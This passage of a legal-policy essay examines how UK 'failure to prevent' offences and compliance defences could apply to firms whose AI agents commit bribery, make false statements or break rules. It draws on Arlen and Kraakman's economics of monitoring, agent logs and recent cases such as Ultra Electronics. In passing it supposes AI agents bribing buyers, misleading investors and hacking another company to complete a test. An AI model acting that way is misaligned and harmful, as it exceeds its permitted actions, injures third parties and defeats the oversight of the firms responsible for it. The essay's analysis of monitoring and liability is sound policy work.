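Under its guidance, the SFO uses the six principles as a framework for evaluating a company's compliance programme, and considers whether the programme works in practice. The procedures defence depends on the state of the programme at the time of the offence, but later improvements can also count when the SFO decides whether to prosecute. This is a further reason to record versions, because a firm that has changed its model or payment rules since the bribe must be able to show what was in place at the time.

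The US Department of Justice has more detailed guidance on AI. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024) tells prosecutors to ask how a company governs its use of AI, whether it has controls to ensure that the technology is used only for its intended purposes, and how it monitors and enforces accountability. Prosecutors should also ask what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess AI. Good answers are not a defence, but they can affect whether prosecutors charge the company and how large a penalty they seek. British prosecutors could use these questions almost unchanged, but they would still need a standard for deciding which answers are good enough.

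A duty in UK financial regulation comes closer to such a standard, though it falls on individuals. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in an area the manager is responsible for, and the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it. The regulator has to prove this, and can then fine the manager even if nobody has committed a crime. So if a bank's AI trading agent broke a rule that did not depend on anyone's state of mind, the regulator could ask what the responsible manager had done to prevent it.

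Reasonable procedures are useful for AI agents because they require the firm to decide in advance who is responsible for what. In the running case, the sales director might say that the agent was engineering's responsibility, and the chief engineer might say that payments were the sales team's. Naming an owner for each agent would settle that dispute, but it would be unfair to name someone who cannot change the agent's permissions or stop it.

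### When no known procedure is reliable

The Ministry of Justice accepts that no procedures can prevent all bribery. A single failure by an AI agent, like one by an employee, therefore does not prove that a firm's procedures were unreasonable. The harder problem is that a firm may know from the start that its agent will sometimes misbehave and that none of its methods for detecting this works consistently.

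A court would probably first ask whether the firm used the controls that work. An approved list of payees is a fairly good control for the consultancy fee, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the agent or predict its behaviour. The firm would find it hard to defend itself by arguing that AI alignment is an unsolved problem when a basic payment control would have been enough.

Showing that other firms were equally careless would be a weak defence. In an American civil case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An English jury deciding what was reasonable "in all the circumstances" could likewise decide that a firm should have set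 payment limits on its AI agents, even if few other firms did.

False statements are harder to prevent. A firm can block a payment to a stranger, but it can't write a list of approved sentences for an agent that answers investors' questions. It can test the agent, restrict it to certain documents and sample its messages, but some false statements will still get through. One sensible approach is to compare the agent with the people who would otherwise do the job. If salespeople mislead one customer in 200 and the agent misleads one in 1,000, it would be perverse to call the firm unreasonable for using the agent. Few firms have measured either rate, but a firm that had honestly measured both would be in a much stronger position than one that had assumed the agent was better.

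In some cases, reasonable procedures should mean not deploying the agent. The case for this is strongest when a failure would be serious, the firm can't separate the dangerous acts from the rest of the work, and people could do the job instead. An agent that writes to investors with nobody reading the messages may meet all three conditions. More often, reasonable procedures will only limit what the agent can do. The sales agent could find customers and draft bids, but have no power to pay anyone. The agent that runs a whole division is closer to the cases where the firm shouldn't deploy, because a human who approved all its important decisions would be running the division. If the board won't accept that and can't supervise the agent in any other way, it is hard to see any reasonable procedure except not giving the agent the division.

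If the harm was of a new kind, firms could fairly object that a jury was banning a use of AI after the event, without warning. Official guidance could reduce this problem by naming in advance the powers that no agent should have without human approval. The Home Office already has to publish guidance on the fraud offence, and Parliament could require the same for an offence covering AI agents. The guidance would need revising much more often than the 2011 bribery guide, perhaps every few months, or firms would be following advice about models no longer in use.

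## Whether the duty would change what firms do

A firm that supervises its AI agents will find more wrongdoing than one that doesn't. If the law fines the firm for what it finds, the firm would have been better off not supervising them. The American legal scholar Arlen raised this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), writing about companies that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman compared the kinds of law that might solve it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Their argument is the main economic case for giving firms a procedures defence, though they would not make it a complete defence.

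### When it pays not to look

The argument starts from a simple formula:

**expected fines = number of crimes × chance of detection × fine for each crime**

Suppose that a firm's AI agents commit 10 crimes a year if nobody monitors them, and that prosecutors have a 10% chance of detecting each one. The firm should expect to pay one fine a year (10 × 0.1). If it monitors the agents, it corrects some faults and the number of crimes falls to 6. But its staff now know about the remaining crimes and have written reports about them, so the chance of detection rises to 50%. The firm should now expect to pay three fines a year (6 × 0.5), even though its agents commit four fewer crimes.

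Larger fines don't help. If the fine rises from £1 million to £10 million, the extra cost of monitoring rises from £2 million to £20 million.

These numbers are invented, and Arlen and Kraakman's own example is milder. Their hypothetical firm expects one fine without monitoring (five crimes at 20%) and one and a half with it (three crimes at 50%). Monitoring lowers expected fines when it prevents more liability than it reveals. If it reduced the 10 crimes in the invented example to 1, the firm would expect only half a fine.

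The problem arises only with what Arlen and Kraakman call "policing measures", which raise the chance of detection. Strict liability does encourage "preventive measures", which make a crime harder to commit without making it easier to detect. For example, if a rule that agents can pay only approved suppliers reduced the 10 crimes to 2, and the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the firm would expect a fifth of a fine instead of one. So strict liability might work quite well for the consultancy fee in the running case. It would work badly for an agent that writes to investors, because the main way to catch false statements is to read the messages, which is a policing measure.

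### How good the defence has to be

Suppose the firm has a procedures defence, which succeeds with probability *d* if it monitors its agents and always fails if it doesn't. The firm then expects 3 × (1 − *d*) fines with monitoring and one fine without it, so monitoring reduces its expected fines only if *d* is more than two thirds. If the defence works half the time, a firm that monitors expects one and a half fines and would still do better not to monitor. On Arlen and Kraakman's milder figures, *d* needs to exceed only one third.

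The true threshold is higher, because monitoring costs money and the crimes it prevents might have been profitable. Suppose the fine is £1 million, monitoring costs £100,000 a year, and each of the four prevented crimes would have earned the firm £25,000. Monitoring then has to save at least £200,000 in expected fines, which requires a *d* of about 73%.

Arlen and Kraakman object to a complete defence for firms with reasonable procedures because such a firm would not pay for the crimes that still happen, and so would have no reason to consider running fewer agents. They would set a high penalty and reduce it for firms that monitor, investigate and report, but those firms would still pay the harm done divided by the chance of detection.

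If each crime does £100,000 of harm, that remaining penalty is £200,000 per detected crime at a firm with 50% detection. The monitored firm expects to pay £600,000 a year (6 × 0.5 × £200,000), which equals the harm its agents do. By the same formula, the unmonitored firm would pay £1 million per detected crime and expect to pay £1 million a year, before any extra penalty for neglecting its duties. Monitoring therefore saves the firm money if it costs less than £400,000 a year, including lost profits.

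Arlen made the point more practically in a 2013 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. A firm that did everything right would escape criminal liability but still face civil penalties. Without those penalties, Arlen said, firms could design pay schemes that encourage crime, report the crimes and keep the profits. A firm with AI agents could do this by setting them extreme sales targets. There is a good case for making such a firm give up the profit from a bribe even if its defence succeeds.

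### What this means for agent logs

Arlen and Kraakman's main example of a policing measure is a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings can deter fraud, but they are also evidence against the firm. An AI agent's logs are similar, except that they may record every step of the agent's work. Under strict liability, the firm in the numerical example has three choices:

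- Delete the logs. There are 10 crimes at 10% detection, so the firm expects one fine.
- Keep the logs but never read them. There are still 10 crimes, but investigators can now demand the logs. If that raises the chance of detection to 40%, the firm expects four fines.
- Keep the logs and read them. There are 6 crimes at 50% detection, so the firm expects three fines.

Deleting the logs is the cheapest choice for the firm and probably the worst for everyone else. But if the law required firms to keep their logs, the firm would face three fines if it read them and four if it didn't, so it would pay to read them even without a defence. On these figures, reading pays whenever unread logs give prosecutors more than a 30% chance of detecting each crime. A duty to keep records could therefore provide some of the same incentive as the defence, and it depends much less on how a jury will judge the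 firm's procedures.

Paying whistleblowers could have the same effect, by making crimes easier to detect at firms that don't look for them. Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting* reports that the government intends to go ahead with plans to do so. An engineer who knows what is in an AI agent's logs might come forward for a reward.

Arlen and Kraakman point out that brokers often cannot tell whether anyone will listen to the recordings. Under strict liability, the firm gains if brokers fear being caught, so it has a reason to say it will listen and then save money by not doing so. The brokers may guess this and ignore the threat. The firm would gain little from the same bluff with an AI agent, because the agent improves only if someone reads the logs and changes it. The bluff might still work on the managers who set the agent's targets.

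The present law gives firms an even stronger reason not to look than the example suggests. If no human intended or knew about an agent's bribes, the firm has committed no bribery offence, so its expected fine is zero. Suppose the sales director then reads the logs, realises that the agent is bribing a buyer in instalments, and renews the agent's budget for the next instalment. The director may now be guilty of bribery, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 would make the firm guilty too, with no procedures defence. The prosecutor could prove what the director knew from the same logs that the firm could use to prove it monitored its agent.

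This danger is limited, because the director gets into trouble only by letting the payments continue. The risk is greatest at a firm that generates 500 warnings a month and has nobody with time to deal with them, since a suspicious manager who leaves a warning unopened could be wilfully blind. The safest arrangement is to let whoever reads the warnings freeze a payment before investigating it.

### The record since 2011

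Section 7 of the Bribery Act came into force in July 2011. It has led to some very large payments but few trials, because most companies have pleaded guilty or made a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), which a judge has to approve. These are the best-known cases:

| Company | Year | How the case ended | What the company paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bank | 2015 | DPA | $32.2 million, including compensation to Tanzania |
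| Sweett Group | 2016 | Guilty plea | £2.25 million, plus costs |
| Rolls-Royce | 2017 | DPA, which also covered other offences | £497 million, plus interest and costs |
| Skansen Interiors | 2018 | Conviction by a jury | Nothing |
| Airbus | 2020 | DPA | €991 million in the UK, including costs |
| Petrofac | 2021 | Guilty plea | £77 million, including costs |
| Glencore | 2022 | Guilty plea, mostly to bribery itself | £276 million, plus costs |
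| Entain | 2023 | DPA | £585 million, plus costs and a charitable payment |
| Ultra Electronics | 2026 | DPA | £10 million, plus costs |

Sweett, a construction consultancy, was the first company convicted under section 7. Skansen was the first to contest the charge, according to Shearman & Sterling's *UK Jury Returns Guilty Verdict in First Contested Failure to Prevent Bribery* (2018). The bribes were for contracts worth £6 million. Skansen was dormant and had no assets by the time it was sentenced, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge and it paid nothing. Skansen had investigated the bribery and reported it to the authorities, but its defence still failed, which is awkward for anyone who wants firms to investigate themselves.

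The record has long gaps. Alston & Bird (2026) count the Ultra agreement of 1 May 2026 as the SFO's 13th DPA and its first since 2021. Some of the 13 concerned fraud or false accounting rather than bribery. The count excludes the Entain agreement, which was with the Crown Prosecution Service.

Ultra, a defence and aerospace company, admitted three counts of failing to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd* (Hilliard, 2026) sets out the facts agreed between the company and the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). In Oman, employees discussed paying about £1.3 million for a "fixer" who could win an airport contract. After winning it, Ultra's joint venture paid that sum under a consultancy agreement. The parties agreed that some or all of it was probably meant for an official. The judge made no findings against any individual,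 and the SFO charged none.

The case illustrates why a company might report itself. Ultra began its investigation in early 2018, after a business partner of its Algerian agent threatened to sue over unpaid fees and mentioned "dubious" payments. Algerian newspapers were reporting corruption allegations at about the same time, so the matter was already becoming public when Ultra went to the SFO that March. Because Ultra did not tell the SFO about Oman until 2022, its penalty was reduced by 45% rather than the 50% that the most cooperative companies have received.

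Neither discount would be enough in the numerical example. Halving three expected fines leaves one and a half, and the firm that never looked expects only one. But a DPA also spares a company a conviction, which may be worth more than the discount to a firm that depends on government contracts. Ultra argued that a conviction might stop it from bidding for such contracts, though the SFO noted that a section 7 conviction does not automatically ban a company from bidding in the UK.

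More trials are coming, but slowly. The Serious Fraud Office alleges in *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* that intermediaries of United Insurance Brokers bribed officials in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016 to win reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. If the company contests the charge, this will be the SFO's first section 7 case before a jury. The trial is set for June 2027, more than eleven years after the last alleged bribe (MLex, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*).

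The tax offences have been slower still to produce prosecutions. They came into force in September 2017, and the tax authority, HMRC, obtained its first charging decision in the first half of 2025. Ross Martin's *HMRC make first Corporate Criminal Offences prosecution* reports that by 30 June of that year HMRC had 11 live investigations, was reviewing 27 other possible cases and had rejected 121. By July 2026 it had 13 investigations, according to White's *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud* (2026). The defendant in that first case is Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, and the alleged fraud involves claims for research tax credits. Mondaq's *From paper tiger to a real bite* gives a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027, ten years after the offences came into force.

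No prosecutor appears to have announced a charge under the fraud offence by late 2026. That is weak evidence of whether the offence works, because it covers only conduct since 1 September 2025 and the Ultra investigation took eight years.

### Better compliance, and perhaps less crime

There is reasonable evidence that section 7 changed what companies do about bribery. A 2015 government survey of 500 small and medium-sized exporters found that about two thirds had heard of the Bribery Act or its corporate offence, and about four in ten had put procedures in place. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 thought well of the offence but wanted faster investigations. O'Sullivan credits the model with "many regulatory successes" and notes that other countries, such as Australia, have copied it.

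Ultra made bigger changes than most. It appointed a chief compliance officer who reports to the board, cut its use of intermediaries, trained its staff and audited its financial controls. But it did much of this under new owners and during a criminal investigation, so the case is better evidence of the effect of a prosecution than of the effect of the duty alone. Ultra also had a compliance programme at the time of the alleged bribes, and it didn't prevent them.

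Nobody can tell from these cases whether there is less bribery. As Arlen said in the 2013 interview, researchers see only the crimes that someone detects or suspects, so a fall in convictions may mean less crime or less enforcement. The SFO made no DPAs between 2021 and 2026, for example, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that British companies stopped paying bribes. The cause of the growth in compliance departments is also unclear, since US prosecutors were pursuing foreign bribery in those years and many large British companies had to satisfy them too.

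AI agents might make it easier to study whether the duty would change what firms do. A regulator could run the same 200 mock bids on the agents of a sample of firms before a new offence came into force and again a year later, which it could not do with salespeople. The results would be imperfect, because agents may behave differently in tests and the models would have changed in the meantime. A comparison with similar agents in a country without the offence would help separate the effect of the offence from the effect of changes in the models.

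### Paper compliance

The most common objection to a procedures defence is that firms will adopt compliance programmes that only look effective. Arlen opposes a defence based on a compliance programme alone, because effective programmes are "all too easy to fake" and a firm already protected from liability has no reason to report the misconduct it finds. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) likewise argues that countries should not exempt a company from liability just because it has adopted an apparently effective programme.

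For AI agents, some of the programme is software, which is harder to fake. A court can find out whether a payment filter was running on the day of the bribe, and an expert can test whether it would have stopped the payment. Arlen and Kraakman similarly think courts can assess video cameras or tape recorders more easily than people's efforts to detect fraud. Human review of an agent's work is still easy to fake, but the records may expose it, for example by showing that a reviewer approved 400 payments in ten minutes, too quickly to have read them. Parliament could also limit the defence to firms that promptly reported any serious incident they found, which section 7 does not require.

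A related objection is that leniency makes crime more profitable. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that if deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, reducing penalties for firms that report themselves or adopt compliance programmes can increase the harm to society. Suppose a bribe earns a firm £300,000 and carries a 10% chance of a £1 million fine. The firm expects to gain £200,000. If its compliance programme would halve the fine, the expected gain rises to £250,000. To remove the incentive, the penalty has to be large enough that the firm expects to lose money on the bribe even after the discount. Better evidence about the programme does not solve this problem.

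### Uncertainty about what is enough

After fifteen years, courts have made very few rulings on what counts as "adequate procedures". Ultra conceded that its procedures were inadequate, so the judge did not have to decide the point. O'Sullivan thinks courts applying the defence still look for a human at fault and rely on vague ideas of corporate culture.

Firms don't know *d*, the chance in the numerical example that the defence succeeds. A firm that has read about Skansen may guess that its defence would succeed half the time, and conclude that it is better not to monitor. If official guidance named specific controls and prosecutors respected it, the same firm might put its chances at 90%. Its expected fines with monitoring would then fall from 1.5 to 0.3, well below the one fine it expects without monitoring. Guidance would therefore save firms legal fees and could also determine whether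 they monitor their agents at all.

If guidance is too precise, firms may do only what it lists. It would be sensible to be precise about controls that are easy to check, such as keeping logs and limiting payments, and otherwise to require what is reasonable for the firm.

### Small firms and junior owners

A three-person company can't afford a compliance department. In the 2015 survey, though, about nine in ten of the exporters that knew of the Bribery Act said it had made no real difference to their ability or plans to export. Supervising an agent could cost more than writing an anti-bribery policy, but the cost depends largely on what the firm allows the agent to do. If the agent pays ten new suppliers a month and each check takes three minutes, the checks take half an hour a month. Testing the model is much more expensive, and thousands of small firms would waste money by repeating the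 same tests, so developers should do most of the testing and publish the results.

The defence could also lead firms to name a junior employee as the "owner" of an agent and blame that person when something goes wrong. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, explains the development of corporate criminal law as the result of companies and their employees shifting the risk of liability to each other. A firm could easily shift that risk to an agent's owner.

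The offence gives some protection against this, because the defendant is the firm, and it has to show that its procedures were good enough, not just that an employee made a mistake. If the owner had 900 alerts a week and no power to stop the agent, appointing an owner was a weak procedure. But the firm can still dismiss the owner, and its lawyers may tell prosecutors that the procedures would have worked if the owner had followed instructions. Courts should therefore ask who decided how much time and authority the owner had. That person is usually more senior, and Arlen also thinks prosecutors should look for those responsible higher up in management.

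### Fines and the largest developers

A fine that would ruin a small company may be a minor expense for a large AI developer. The €991 million that Airbus paid in the UK was less than 2% of its 2019 revenue, although it also paid about €2.08 billion in France and about €526 million in the United States. However, the sentencing guideline for bribery says that a fine should have "a real economic impact" on management and shareholders, and the law sets no upper limit.

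The way courts calculate these fines would be a bigger problem. For bribery, they normally start with the gross profit that the company made or sought from the contract and then multiply it. In Ultra's case the multiplier was three. This works when an agent bribes a buyer to win a contract, but when an agent hacks another company to complete a test, there is no contract and so no profit to multiply.

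Under the same guideline, a court that can't estimate the gain starts with 10% to 20% of the revenue from the relevant part of the business. A developer that earned £10 billion from its agents during the period of the offence would face a starting figure of at least £1 billion. The guideline does not cover hacking, so a new offence would need its own version of this rule.

Such a company may care more about a DPA's conditions than about the financial penalty. Ultra's DPA requires it to maintain an effective compliance programme and report on it to the SFO every year for three years, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. A similar agreement with an AI developer could require it to keep its agents' logs, report every break-in and let outside experts check its test environments before it trains another model. Even a developer that can easily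 pay £1 billion might work hard to avoid a six-month delay in training.
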